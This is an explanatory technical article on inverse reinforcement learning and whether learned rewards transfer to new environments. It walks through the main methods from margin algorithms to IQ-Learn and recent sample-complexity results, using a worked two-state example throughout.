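# Reward approximation in inverse reinforcement learning and when a learned reward transfers to new settings

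## Rewards, policies and the argument for learning the reward

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of inferring a reward function from observed behaviour. A reward function assigns a number to each situation or action, with higher numbers for better ones. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an engineer writes the reward function and an algorithm searches for behaviour that earns a high total. In IRL, the algorithm receives a record of behaviour from a demonstrator, a person or system that already performs the task, and looks for a reward function that would explain it. Russell (1998) introduced the problem in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)*, and Ng and Russell (2000) gave three algorithms for it in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. Economists had worked on a closely related problem, called dynamic discrete choice, since the 1980s.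 Rawat and Rust (2026) compare the two traditions in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*.

An early success was helicopter flight. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) describes how researchers recovered an expert pilot's preferences over 24 features from recorded flights, then used these as the reward to teach a remote-controlled helicopter advanced manoeuvres. The largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of is in Google Maps, where a team fitted a reward with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips. The resulting recommendations improved global route quality by 16 to 24%.

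People usually want the reward so that they can use it beyond the recorded behaviour. But a reward that explains that behaviour may not produce good behaviour in a new setting.

### States, actions and values

Most work on IRL describes the world as a Markov decision process. At each step the world is in some state s, the agent takes an action a, and the world moves to a next state s′ with probability P(s′ | s, a). These probabilities are called the dynamics, or transition law. "Markov" means that they depend only on the current state and action. The reward function r(s, a) assigns a number to each step; some authors define it on the state alone, or on the whole transition from s to s′. A discount γ between 0 and 1 makes later rewards count for less, so a reward t steps away is multiplied by γ^t. A policy π(a | s) gives the probability of each action in each state.

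Two kinds of value follow. V(s) is the discounted total an agent can expect if it starts in s and follows a given policy. Q(s, a) is the total it can expect if it first takes action a in s and follows the policy from then on. The difference Q(s, a) − V(s) is the advantage of the action. For the best policy these quantities satisfy Bellman's equation:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′), with V(s) = max over a of Q(s, a).

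Under the best policy, then, the best action in each state has an advantage of zero and every worse action has a negative one.

In a world with two states, A and B, an agent can "stay" in its current state or "go" to the other one. Each step spent in B gives a reward of 1, each step in A gives 0, and the discount factor is 0.9. The best policy is to go to B and stay there. Starting from B, the value of this policy is 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. Starting from A, the agent gets 0 for the first step and is then in B, so the value is 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9.

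| State | Button | Next state | Reward | Q | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | stay | A | 0 | 8.1 | −0.9 |
| A | go | B | 0 | 9 | 0 |
| B | stay | B | 1 | 10 | 0 |
| B | go | A | 1 | 9.1 | −0.9 |

One wrong press costs only 0.9, because the agent can correct it on the next step.

### The soft-optimal demonstrator

Real demonstrators do not always choose the best action, and a model that gives zero probability to a recorded action cannot fit the record. Much of IRL theory therefore assumes that the demonstrator maximises reward plus a bonus for randomness. In each state, the bonus is a temperature τ times the policy's entropy, −Σ π(a | s) log π(a | s). Entropy is zero when the policy always picks the same action and greatest when it is equally likely to pick any action.

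The form of the resulting policy takes two lines to derive. In a given state, the demonstrator chooses probabilities q(a) to maximise Σ q(a) Q(s, a) + τ × entropy(q). At the maximum, Q(s, a) − τ log q(a) must come out the same for every action, which gives the soft-optimal policy:

π(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a)/τ) / Σ_b exp(Q(s, b)/τ).

Substituting these probabilities into the objective gives the soft value V(s) = τ log Σ_b exp(Q(s, b)/τ), which replaces the maximum in Bellman's equation. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, proves for τ = 1 that the new equation has exactly one solution. As τ shrinks towards zero, the policy approaches the ordinary optimal policy, and as τ grows, it approaches choosing actions uniformly at random. The formula for the probabilities rearranges to Q(s, a) − V(s) = τ log π(a | s), so an observer who knows the temperature τ and the demonstrator's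 action probabilities can calculate every soft advantage Q(s, a) − V(s).

In the two-state world, the soft value of B is exactly 1 higher than that of A at any temperature, because the same two states can be reached from either one. Moving to B is therefore worth 0.9 more than moving to A, and the demonstrator presses the button that leads to B with probability 1/(1 + exp(−0.9/τ)), which is 71% at τ = 1 and 99.99% at τ = 0.1. The soft values at τ = 1 are about 12.4 for A and 13.4 for B, higher than 9 and 10 because they include the entropy bonus.

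Economists derive the same formula from a different assumption. Their agent always picks the best option, but its payoffs include random shocks that only the agent can see. If the shocks follow a Gumbel distribution, which is roughly bell-shaped, the observer sees the same probabilities as above. Kang proves that no one can distinguish the two models using only records of states, actions and next states. Whether the 29% of presses that lead to A are noise or have good hidden reasons makes no difference for predicting behaviour, but it might matter a good deal to someone deciding whether a machine should reproduce them.

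### Copying the behaviour or inferring the reward

Behavioural cloning fits a policy to the demonstrations by supervised learning, without using a reward. The state is the input and the demonstrator's action is the label. In the two-state world, this means counting how often the demonstrator took each action in each state. If it pressed "go" on 71% of its visits to A, the clone will do the same. As Rawat and Rust point out, the method does not assume that the demonstrator's actions are good. It also does not need the dynamics.

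An IRL algorithm works from much the same record. Kang describes the standard data as a log of states, actions and next states, without the rewards. The algorithm also needs an account of how the demonstrator's wants turn into actions, and some knowledge of which states actions lead to. Arora and Doshi define the task as finding the reward that best explains a set of recorded trajectories, given a decision process without its reward function.

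The extra assumptions let the learner infer a reward, which an algorithm can then optimise. Suppose the demonstrator has temperature 1 and starts in A or B with equal chance. A perfect clone of the demonstrator collects a discounted reward of 6.9 on average. A learner that optimises the true reward without the entropy bonus collects 9.5. So a learned reward can lead to better behaviour than the demonstrator's, even in the same environment.

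### Four premises

The bigger claim for IRL is that a learned reward transfers to changed environments better than a learned policy does. In Arora and Doshi's account of Russell's argument, even a slight change, such as in the noise level of the transitions, probably makes a learned policy unusable because there is no straightforward way to revise it. The reward function carries over unchanged. Ng and Russell called the reward function the "most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task", a line that The Gradient's *Learning from humans* repeats when introducing the field. More recent authors are more cautious. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024) write in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that IRL "is believed to" give the more transferable description. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) write in *Inferring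 Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that a reward can transfer "in principle".

Call the place where the demonstrator acted the source environment, and the place where the learner must act the target. Written out, the argument has four premises:

1. A policy is tied to its dynamics.
2. What the demonstrator wants is not.
3. Behaviour reveals what the demonstrator wants.
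4. The learner can plan in the target environment.

If all four hold, a learner can infer the reward in the source setting, plan again in the target, and do there what the demonstrator would have wanted, whereas a cloned policy can only repeat the responses it learned in the source.

A policy depends on the dynamics it was made for, which is easy to see when they change drastically. Suppose the two buttons swap effects, so that "stay" moves the agent and "go" leaves it where it is. Starting in A, the old best policy presses "go" forever and collects 0. Starting in B, it presses "stay", moves to A and gets stuck there, collecting 1. A learner that replanned with the true reward would collect 9 from A and 10 from B.

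A milder change may do no harm. If each button does the opposite of its label one time in ten, the best policy is still "go" in A and "stay" in B, and this holds until the buttons fail half the time. Russell's remark about noise is therefore false in this world, though it is true in some others. *Lifetime policy reuse and the importance of task capacity* (2021) similarly finds that a near-optimal policy stays near-optimal when the dynamics are highly similar in the important states, but can fail when strong changes often take it to states where it performs poorly. The premise therefore assumes a change large enough, and in the right places, to alter which action is best. It also assumes that the policy takes no input about the dynamics. If the state included the wiring, and the demonstrator had worked under both wirings, a clone would handle the swap.

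The claim that wants do not depend on dynamics rests on two assumptions. The first is that a reward function can express the wants. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) proves that in some environments there are tasks that no Markov reward function can express. In the two-state world, an example is the instruction "use only one button, whichever you like". Always pressing "stay" and always pressing "go" both obey it. But any reward that makes both policies optimal also makes it optimal to press "stay" in A and "go" in B, which breaks the instruction.

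The other assumption is that the same reward function holds in both places. Hao, van der Laan and colleagues (2026) make it in *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, where source and target share their states, actions and reward function. Economists rely on it when they forecast the effects of untried policies. Rawat and Rust give the example of Denmark, which has long taxed new cars heavily and with little variation, so past data cannot directly show what a lower tax would do. A team estimated car buyers' preferences under the high tax and computed how the market would settle under other rates. They found that a lower tax on cars combined with a higher one on petrol could raise most citizens' welfare and total revenue from cars while cutting carbon dioxide emissions. The forecast is valid only if the tax does not change what people like about cars.

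Most of the technical difficulty lies in the premise that behaviour reveals wants. Behaviour does not pick out one reward, since many rewards fit the same behaviour. Even the weaker claim that behaviour reveals something about wants requires a known link from wants to actions. Hao and colleagues call the soft-optimality of the source policy a key assumption, and Villin and colleagues take the temperature, τ, as known in their main results. The temperature matters because behaviour fixes only the ratio of reward to temperature. If an observer sees 71% of presses lead to B and knows that the reward in A is 0, they will infer a reward of 1 in B if they assume τ = 1, and a reward of 2 if they assume τ = 2. Real observers also have a finite number of demonstrations, so they can only estimate the 71%.

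Planning with a learned reward in the target is trivial in a two-state world but can be hard in larger ones. The learner must know where actions lead in the target, be able to try them, or have data from there. Hao and colleagues assume a separate set of recorded transitions from the target. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour assume access to an algorithm that finds a near-optimal policy for any given reward with high probability. Such algorithms can require a lot of computation. According to Rawat and Rust, one sweep of the simplest exact method takes a number of operations proportional to the number of actions times the square of the number of states. Dividing each of d continuous variables into N grid points gives N^d states, so six variables with ten points each give a million. A learner that must act in the target immediately, with no model or data, cannot make use of a reward, but it could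 still act with a cloned policy. This is one reason to take seriously the finding that a cloned policy sometimes transfers better than a learned reward.

### What counts as transfer

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour give the claim an exact form. They describe a policy by its occupancy measure μ(s, a), the discounted share of time that an agent following the policy spends taking action a in state s:

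μ(s, a) = (1 − γ) E[Σ γ^t 1{s_t = s, a_t = a}].

The symbol 1{…} equals 1 when the condition inside holds and 0 otherwise, and the factor 1 − γ makes the shares add up to one. The score of a policy under a reward r is its average reward plus, for a soft-optimal agent, the average entropy bonus:

J(r, μ) = Σ r(s, a) μ(s, a) + τ × (average entropy).

Their own definition allows other regularisers in place of entropy. The suboptimality, or regret, of a policy under dynamics P is its shortfall from the best score that any policy can reach there:

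SubOpt_P(r, μ) = max over μ′ of J(r, μ′) − J(r, μ).

Now write r^E for the demonstrator's true reward, r̂ for the learned one, and RL_P(r̂) for the occupancy measure of the policy that is optimal for r̂ under P. The learned reward is ε-transferable to a set of transition laws if

SubOpt_P(r^E, RL_P(r̂)) ≤ ε for every P in the set.

A learned reward is ε-transferable to a set of transition laws if, for every law in the set, planning with the learned reward gives a policy that is at most ε suboptimal under the true reward. It is exactly transferable if this holds with ε = 0. Villin and colleagues use the same notion for tasks with a fixed number of steps, and look for the reward that minimizes the worst suboptimality over a finite set of transition laws.

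The definition does not require r̂ to match r^E numerically. Arora and Doshi explain that comparing the two rewards directly would be misleading, because rewards can differ everywhere yet share their optimal policies, or agree almost everywhere yet produce very different behaviour. Comparing policies state by state can also mislead, since a mistake in one crucial state can ruin the task. They therefore recommend comparing the policies' values under the true reward. This requires knowing the true reward, so it is possible only in tests where the experimenter chose it.

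The factor 1 − γ also rescales values and regret, so the values 9 and 10 in the two-state world become 0.9 and 1. Villin and colleagues add up rewards over the steps of an episode, so they report regret on a third scale.

The observer who guessed the wrong temperature learned a reward of 2 in B, where the true reward is 1. A learner that optimises this reward at τ = 1 presses the button for B 86% of the time, whereas the soft-optimal rate under the true reward is 71%. If A and B are equally likely starts, the best possible score is 1.29 and this learner falls short of it by 0.06. Swapping the wiring doesn't change the shortfall, because the learner replans and the same calculation applies with the labels exchanged. The doubled reward is therefore 0.06-transferable to the set that contains both wirings. With the buttons swapped, a clone of the demonstrator heads for A 71% of the time and falls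 short by 0.38.

### Kinds of new setting

The definition covers only changes in the dynamics. People also use "transfer" for several other kinds of change, and evidence about one kind may not apply to the others.

- Changed dynamics: the states, actions and wants stay the same, and actions lead somewhere else. Villin and colleagues mention objects of different mass or friction in a robotics lab and different road conditions in a driving simulator.

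- A changed discount: the learner looks further ahead than the demonstrator did, or less far. Suppose that pressing "go" costs 2. At a discount of 0.9 the move from A to B is worth 9 − 2 = 7, and at 0.5 it is worth 1 − 2 = −1, so the best policy stays in A. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves that for a wide class of models of the demonstrator there is no general guarantee of robust transfer to a new discount or to new dynamics, even when the new ones are close to the old.

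- Different available actions: a clone has no probability for a third button. A reward that depends on states alone still ranks the button once the learner knows where it leads, but a reward listed by state and action has a blank there. The set-ups of Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour and of Hao and colleagues keep the actions fixed, so their guarantees do not reach this case.

- Different start states: if a demonstrator who never errs always starts in B, the record contains one fact, that in B it presses "stay". A clone has nothing to go on in A. A learner that concludes from the record that B is the better state can plan its way there.

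- States that no demonstration reached: here the reward itself has to extend to something new. The usual device is to write it as a weighted sum of features, r(s, a) = w₁φ₁(s, a) + … + w_kφ_k(s, a), so that weights learned in old states apply in new ones. If a lamp burns in B and the lamp is what the demonstrator likes, a learner with "lamp on" among its features can score a third state C. Arora and Doshi expect that a learned reward will probably just need extending to new states, where a policy would have to go if those states matter. That is optimistic unless the features are the right ones.

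- A new learner trained from scratch: the environment stays as it was, and a fresh policy learns from the recovered reward alone. Arora and Doshi allow that such a learner may use the reward as is when it shares the demonstrator's environment and goals. But a fresh policy is drawn to whatever the learned reward scores highest, including actions that the demonstrator avoided and on which the record holds little data. An error there costs nothing while the algorithm is only explaining the demonstrations, and can cost a great deal once a new learner starts to optimise.

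## How a reward is estimated from demonstrations

Most IRL methods pick a reward, work out how someone maximising it would behave, compare that behaviour with the demonstrations and adjust the reward. They differ in how they make the comparison and in whether they need the environment's dynamics, a simulator or only the demonstrations. The oldest methods are now used mainly as ideas within newer ones. In June 2026 Kang named four families that dominate the machine-learning literature: adversarial IRL, occupancy matching, inverse soft Q-learning and offline maximum likelihood.

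### Margins

For the first two of the three algorithms in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell assume that the learner knows the dynamics and the demonstrator's whole policy, and that this policy is optimal.

Suppose the reward depends only on the state, and write it as a vector R with one entry per state. Let a₁ stand for the action that the demonstrator takes in each state, and let P_a be the matrix of transition probabilities under action a. Solving Bellman's equation for the demonstrator's policy gives V = (I − γP_a₁)⁻¹R. The policy is optimal exactly when no other action leads to better states on average:

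(P_a₁ − P_a)(I − γP_a₁)⁻¹R ≥ 0, in every state and for every other action a.

In the two-state world, a₁ is whichever button leads to B, and the condition reduces to R(B) ≥ R(A). A reward of zero everywhere satisfies it. As The Gradient explains, Ng and Russell chose among the rewards that satisfy the condition by maximising the gap between the best and next-best actions, minus a penalty λ on the total size of the rewards. The penalty drives most rewards to zero. They also capped each reward, because the gap could otherwise grow without limit. A linear-programming solver can find the answer.

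For the two-state world, adding up the gaps gives the objective 2(R(B) − R(A)) − λ(|R(A)| + |R(B)|). With a cap of 1 and λ below 2, the estimated reward is 1 in B and −1 in A, which ranks the states correctly. With λ above 2, the estimated reward is zero in both. When the reward is nonzero, its size is set by the cap. Raising the cap to 10 makes the difference between the states 20, although the true difference is 1.

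The third algorithm needs only recorded trajectories and a way to run other policies. It represents the reward as a weighted sum of features and starts a list of policies with one random policy. It then finds the weights under which the demonstrator earns more reward than every policy on the list by the widest margin, computes the best policy for those weights, adds that policy to the list and repeats.

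Margin methods suit a demonstrator who never makes mistakes. Rawat and Rust report the later objection that these methods assume the demonstration is clearly better than the alternatives under a single reward function, when real demonstrations are noisy and the features always miss something. For example, the behaviour of the demonstrator who presses the wrong button 29% of the time is exactly optimal only if the reward is equal in A and B.

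### Matching features

Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, dropped the aim of finding the right reward and tried only to perform as well as the demonstrator. They assumed that the true reward is w·φ(s), a weighted sum of known features with unknown weights w. The value of a policy is then w·μ(π), where

μ(π) = E[Σ γ^t φ(s_t)]

collects the discounted total of each feature. If the learner's totals are within ε of the demonstrator's, its value is within ε too, for any weights whose absolute values sum to at most 1. The learner never needs to know which weights are the true ones.

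The simpler of their two algorithms works like this:

1. Estimate the demonstrator's totals, μ_E, from the record. Pick any policy and call its totals μ̄.
2. Set the weights to w = μ_E − μ̄.
3. Find the best policy for the reward w·φ and compute its totals.
4. Move μ̄ along the line towards the new policy's totals, to the point closest to μ_E.
5. Stop when μ̄ is within ε of μ_E. Otherwise go back to step 2.

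The method outputs a mixture of the policies found across its iterations, and the learner draws one of them at random at the start of each run. Each iteration requires solving a full reinforcement learning problem, so the method needs known dynamics or a good simulator.

The weights in step 2 are the remaining difference between the demonstrator and the learner, so they shrink toward zero as the match improves. The learner can use them to decide what to do more of next, but they are a poor estimate of what the demonstrator wants. Abbeel and Ng state that their algorithm does not necessarily recover the true reward.

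Matching also ties the learner to the demonstrator's level, bad habits included. Syed and Schapire (2007), in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, removed that ceiling by recasting the problem as a game. One player picks a mixture of policies ψ, and an opponent picks the weights that make it look worst against the demonstrator:

v* = max over ψ of min over w of [w·μ(ψ) − w·μ_E].

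The weights must be non-negative and sum to one, so the designer has to know in advance whether each feature is good or bad. The algorithm starts with equal weights. In each round it finds the best policy for the current weights, then shifts weight from features on which that policy did well relative to the demonstrator to features on which it did worse. After T rounds it returns an equal mixture of the T policies.

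If "in B" is the only feature in the two-state world and the algorithm is told that this feature is good, the game's solution is the best policy, which collects 9.5. A learner that matches features collects 6.9, the same as the demonstrator at temperature 1. The extra 2.6 comes entirely from knowing that the feature is good. Syed and Schapire point out that their algorithm can also run without a demonstrator, and it then finds the best policy for the worst possible weights.

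Both papers give an upper bound on the number of demonstrations needed. Abbeel and Ng's bound is 2k/(ε(1 − γ))² × log(2k/δ) trajectories for k features, a discount of γ, an allowed loss of ε and a failure probability of δ. With 100 features, a discount of 0.9, a failure probability of 5% and an allowed loss of 1 where values can reach 10, the bound is about 166,000. Syed and Schapire's analysis removes the factor k outside the logarithm and gives about 15,000 if the algorithm makes no other approximation errors. They believed that the older algorithm needs fewer demonstrations for the same reason. Both bounds are worst-case guarantees, and under both, halving the allowed loss takes four times as many demonstrations.

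### Maximum entropy

Many mixtures of policies have the same feature totals, and Abbeel and Ng gave no rule for choosing between them. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) proposed choosing the probability distribution over paths that has the greatest entropy among those matching the demonstrator's feature totals. This distribution adds no preference between paths beyond what is needed to match the totals.

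Write f(ζ) for the feature totals along a path ζ, and f̃ for their average over the demonstrated paths. The problem is to maximise −Σ P(ζ) log P(ζ) subject to Σ P(ζ) f(ζ) = f̃. Give each feature a Lagrange multiplier and collect these in a vector θ. At the maximum, log P(ζ) equals θ·f(ζ) plus a constant, so

P(ζ | θ) = exp(θ·f(ζ)) / Z(θ), with Z(θ) = Σ exp(θ·f(ζ)).

The multipliers are reward weights. Two paths with equal reward are equally probable, and a path with one more unit of reward than another is about 2.7 times as probable.

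To fit θ, maximise the average log-probability of the demonstrated paths, L(θ) = θ·f̃ − log Z(θ). The gradient of log Z(θ) is Σ f(ζ) exp(θ·f(ζ)) / Z(θ), which is the model's own expected feature total. Therefore

∇L(θ) = f̃ − Σ P(ζ | θ) f(ζ).

Training adjusts each feature's weight according to the demonstrator's count for that feature minus the model's expected count. If the demonstrator's count is higher, the weight goes up.

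In a small example, each path starts in A and has two moves, and visits to B are counted without discounting. The four possible paths have 0, 1, 1 and 2 visits, and the demonstrator averages 1.4. At θ = 0 all four paths are equally probable and the model's average is 1 visit, so the gradient is 1.4 − 1 = 0.4. A step of size 1 moves θ to 0.4. The paths then have weights 1, 1.49, 1.49 and 2.23, the model's average rises to 1.20, and the gradient falls to 0.20. The updates converge at θ = 0.85, where the model's average is also 1.4.

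Listing every path is impractical in a large environment because the number of paths grows exponentially with their length. Ziebart and colleagues instead compute the model's expected visit counts with two passes over the states. The backward pass sums the exponentiated rewards of all paths leaving each state and uses these sums to compute the probability of each action. The forward pass starts from the initial state distribution, applies those probabilities, and adds up the expected visits to each state. Both passes require known dynamics and a finite set of states.

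When transitions are random, the 2008 version of maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning weights an action by the average of exp(reward) over its outcomes, which wrongly favours gambles. If the demonstrator chooses between a sure reward of 1 and an even chance of 0 or 2, the sure option has weight e ≈ 2.72 and the gamble has weight (1 + 7.39)/2 ≈ 4.19. The model therefore predicts that the demonstrator will gamble 61% of the time, although the average rewards are equal. In 2010 Ziebart and co-authors replaced path entropy with causal entropy, which counts only the randomness in the choice of actions. The solution is then exactly the soft-optimal policy, and the gradient is still a difference of feature counts.

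*A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) called this version the most popular formulation of IRL at the time, and theoretical work from 2026 still builds on it.

### A distribution over rewards

*Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ramachandran and Amir, 2007) estimates a probability distribution over rewards, whereas the methods so far return one reward or none. It combines prior knowledge with evidence from the demonstrator's actions. In the likelihood, as Rawat and Rust describe it, the demonstrator picks actions with probability proportional to exp(Q(s, a)), where Q is the ordinary optimal value without an entropy bonus. The demonstrator therefore sometimes errs at random, but plans as if all its future actions will be optimal.

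Suppose the reward in A is known to be 0 and the reward in B is 0, 1 or 2 with equal prior probability. A press then leads to B with probability 50%, 71% or 86%, respectively. If seven of ten presses lead to B, the posterior probability is 53% for a reward of 1 and about 23% for each of the others. If seventy of a hundred do, the probability of a reward of 1 rises to 99.9%. A learner that has to act in a new environment after only ten presses would benefit from knowing how uncertain the reward still is, which a single best estimate would hide.

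The method can require a lot of computation because, with more than a few candidate rewards, it has to draw samples from the posterior and calculate a new Q for each one. According to *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), this can mean solving the planning problem thousands of times. The paper's algorithm, ValueWalk, instead draws samples of Q and calculates the reward from each, which takes far less computation than calculating Q from a reward.

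Ziebart and colleagues raised a different complaint, about the likelihood. Suppose a driver has three equally good routes from home to work. At the first junction, the driver takes either the direct road or one that later forks in two. A model that splits probability evenly at each junction gives the direct route 50% and the other two 25% each. The maximum-entropy model gives each route a third. Which model is right depends on whether drivers choose whole routes or individual turns, so the question is partly empirical.

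"Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning" tested its method on GPS records from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, covering over 100,000 miles on a network of more than 300,000 road segments. Each model learned from one set of trips and predicted the routes of 7,403 others, given the start and the destination. The maximum-entropy model's most likely route shared 78.8% of its distance with the real one, compared with 77.3% for a model that assigns probabilities junction by junction, 75.3% for a margin method, and 72.4% for predicting the fastest route. These differences are small, but the maximum-entropy model gave the real route almost three times the probability that the junction-by-junction model did, on average.

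### Neural-network rewards

Hand-picked features soon become inadequate in robotics, where the state may be a camera image and the actions are continuous. A neural network can compute the reward instead. The gradient is still the average over demonstrated paths minus the average over the model's paths, but the quantity being averaged is now the derivative of the path's reward with respect to the network's parameters. The second average is hard to compute because the two passes over all states are no longer possible.

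Finn, Levine and Abbeel's guided cost learning (2016) estimates it from samples. As Rawat and Rust describe the method, it trains a policy alongside the reward, uses that policy to generate paths, and corrects for the policy not yet being the right one. To do this, it weights each sampled path by exp(reward) divided by the probability with which the policy generated it. In the two-move example, suppose θ is 0.4 and the policy still presses buttons at random, making the four paths equally likely. The unweighted average is 1 visit to B, while the weighted average is 1.20, the correct value. Between reward updates, the policy trains for only a few iterations rather than to completion.

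Guided cost learning has to run the policy in a simulator or on a real robot, but it does not need a formula for the dynamics. It returns both a reward and a policy. The importance weights become unreliable when the policy rarely produces paths that score highly under the current reward, so the method has to update the policy as the reward changes.

### Why GAIL does not leave a reward behind

Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), which Ho and Ermon also introduced in 2016, starts from the occupancy measure, the share of time that an agent spends on each state and action. Two policies with the same occupancy measure earn the same reward under every reward function. GAIL therefore tries to match the whole measure. It trains a classifier D, the discriminator, to tell the demonstrator's state-action pairs from the learner's, while the learner tries to be mistaken for the demonstrator:

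min over π of max over D of E_demonstrator[log D(s, a)] + E_π[log(1 − D(s, a))].

For a fixed learner, the best discriminator is D = d_E/(d_E + d_π), where d_E and d_π are the occupancy measures of the expert and the learner. The learner then improves its policy by ordinary reinforcement learning, with a reward that increases with D. GAIL needs new runs of the current policy at every stage, but it does not need a model of the dynamics or hand-designed features.

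The two-state world shows what the discriminator contains. The demonstrator has temperature 1 and starts in A or B with equal chance.

| State | Button | True reward | D against a random learner | D at a perfect match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | stay | 0 | 0.26 | 0.50 |
| A | go | 0 | 0.47 | 0.50 |
| B | stay | 1 | 0.66 | 0.50 |
| B | go | 1 | 0.44 | 0.50 |

The discriminator D is useful when the learner presses at random, because it is higher for the better button in each state. But it also rates "go" in A below one half, even though the demonstrator usually presses it there, because the demonstrator spends little time in A. Once the learner matches the demonstrator, D is one half everywhere, so a new learner trained on this saved discriminator would get the same reward for every action. Feature matching has the same weakness, because its reward signal is also the remaining difference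 between the learner and the demonstrator, which disappears when the learner succeeds.

Kang states that the logarithm of D/(1 − D), where D is the discriminator's output, is the log ratio of the demonstrator's and learner's occupancy measures, and that no reward can be extracted from it without further assumptions. Stopping training early does not help much, because the discriminator then reflects how the demonstrator differed from one partly trained learner, and occupancy measures depend on the dynamics of the source environment, as Rawat and Rust note. Adversarial IRL changes the discriminator's form so that part of it can serve as a reward under certain conditions, one of which is that the reward depends only on the state.

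None of this counts against using GAIL to copy behaviour, and it is still used for that. However, its need for fresh runs limits it. Some variants work from recorded data alone, but Kang cites a 2022 finding that their gains over a strong behavioural-cloning baseline came entirely from differences in network architecture and regularisation.

### Reading the reward off Q

Inverse soft Q-learning (IQ-Learn), which Garg and co-authors introduced in 2021, drops both the adversary and the simulator. It fits Q directly. Any Q, right or wrong, is the exact soft value function of some reward, and Bellman's equation gives that reward by rearrangement:

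r_Q(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γ E[V_Q(s′)], with V_Q(s) = log Σ_b exp(Q(s, b)).

The algorithm never has to solve a planning problem, because Q already contains the plan. It chooses Q to maximise

E_demonstrator[r_Q(s, a)] − (1 − γ) E[V_Q(s₀)] − λ E_demonstrator[r_Q(s, a)²/4],

where s₀ is the starting state. Kang's derivation shows what the first two terms do. Substitute the formula for r_Q, and the discounted values of successive states cancel along each trajectory. What remains is the average of Q(s, a) − V_Q(s) over the demonstrator's actions, which is the average log-probability of those actions under the soft-optimal policy. Behavioural cloning maximises the same quantity. The first two terms are therefore a cloning objective, written in terms of Q.

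This leaves the reward open. Adding the same amount to both Q-values in a state changes no action probability, but it does change r_Q. Here are two fits to the demonstrator in the two-state world:

| State | Button | Q, fit 1 | Reward, fit 1 | Q, fit 2 | Reward, fit 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | stay | 0 | −1.12 | 0 | −1.12 |
| A | go | 0.9 | −0.22 | 0.9 | −1.12 |
| B | stay | 0.9 | −0.22 | 1.9 | −0.12 |
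| B | go | 0 | −1.12 | 1.0 | −0.12 |

Both rewards lead a learner to head for B 71% of the time, exactly as the demonstrator does. The first reward is 0.9 higher for pressing the demonstrator's usual button, whatever that button does. The second is the true reward minus a constant, so it is 1 higher for being in B. If someone swaps the buttons' wiring, a learner that replans with the second reward still heads for B 71% of the time, while one that replans with the first does so 29% of the time, exactly as a behavioral clone would.

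Only the penalty on squared rewards distinguishes the two, and it contains no information about what the demonstrator wants. When λ is very small, the penalty selects a compromise, and a learner with that reward heads for B 47% of the time after the swap. Kang reaches the same conclusion in general terms, that the regulariser favours some rewards over others but does not identify the true one.

IQ-Learn can run on recorded transitions alone because it uses the recorded next state in place of the expectation over s′. Offline maximum likelihood, the fourth of Kang's current families, also works from a fixed record but estimates the dynamics first. In the version by Zeng and co-authors (2023), the learner fits a transition model, solves for the soft-optimal policy under the current reward, and then adjusts the reward to make the recorded actions more probable. A penalty lowers the values of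 actions that the data barely cover. Kang regards the method as a neural version of an estimator that economists have used since 1993, with the penalty as the only substantive addition. More recent work fixes the level of Q in each state by convention, then gets the reward from a classifier and a regression.

### How the error falls with more demonstrations

For most of this history, the guarantees for IRL were weaker than those for cloning. Earlier bounds on IRL's excess risk (how much worse the fitted model is than the best one available) shrank in proportion to 1/√n for n demonstrated trajectories, while the bound for maximum-likelihood cloning shrank in proportion to 1/n. This was odd because IRL uses information about the dynamics that cloning does not.

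Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, close the gap for maximum-entropy IRL. They study tasks with a fixed number of steps T and choose the weights θ to minimise

L̂(θ) = J*(θ) − θ·f̃,

where J*(θ) is the best entropy-regularised score that any policy can reach with weights θ. The gradient of this loss is the model's feature counts minus the demonstrator's, so it is the causal-entropy method again. The result needs three things:

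- The reward is a weighted sum of d known, bounded features, and the weights have bounded size.
- The loss curves upwards in every direction at the best-fitting weights θ*. With H for the matrix of second derivatives there, every eigenvalue of H is at least some λ > 0. In other words, no change of weights leaves the behaviour as it was.
- The number of trajectories exceeds a threshold, which rises as λ or the temperature falls. With random dynamics it can also grow with the square of T.

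Then, with probability at least 1 − δ and up to a constant factor,

(θ̂ − θ*)ᵀ H (θ̂ − θ*) ≤ d* log(1/δ)/n + B² log²(1/δ)/(λn²).

B is the bound on the feature totals, and d* is an effective number of parameters, which equals τd when the dynamics are deterministic and the demonstrator is soft-optimal for some weights. The same 1/n rate holds for the excess Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the learned distribution over trajectories is from the demonstrator's. Doubling the data halves the bound on the excess risk, whereas halving the older bounds required four times as much data. In the deterministic, soft-optimal case, the paper also proves that no estimator of the weights can beat this rate by more than logarithmic factors.

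In the two-move example, the curvature H is the variance of the number of visits to B, which is 0.42. The learned weight of 0.85 therefore has a standard error of about 0.15 with 100 demonstrated trips and about 0.08 with 400. The error falls like 1/√n, so the squared error falls like 1/n.

The theorem holds even if the demonstrator is not soft-optimal or does not visit every state, whereas Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's 2024 result on recovering the reward required the demonstrator to visit every state. But if the demonstrator isn't soft-optimal for any weights, θ* is only the best fit within the model, and more data brings the learner closer to that fit. The work is purely theoretical, and they leave open how the rates carry over to practical problems.

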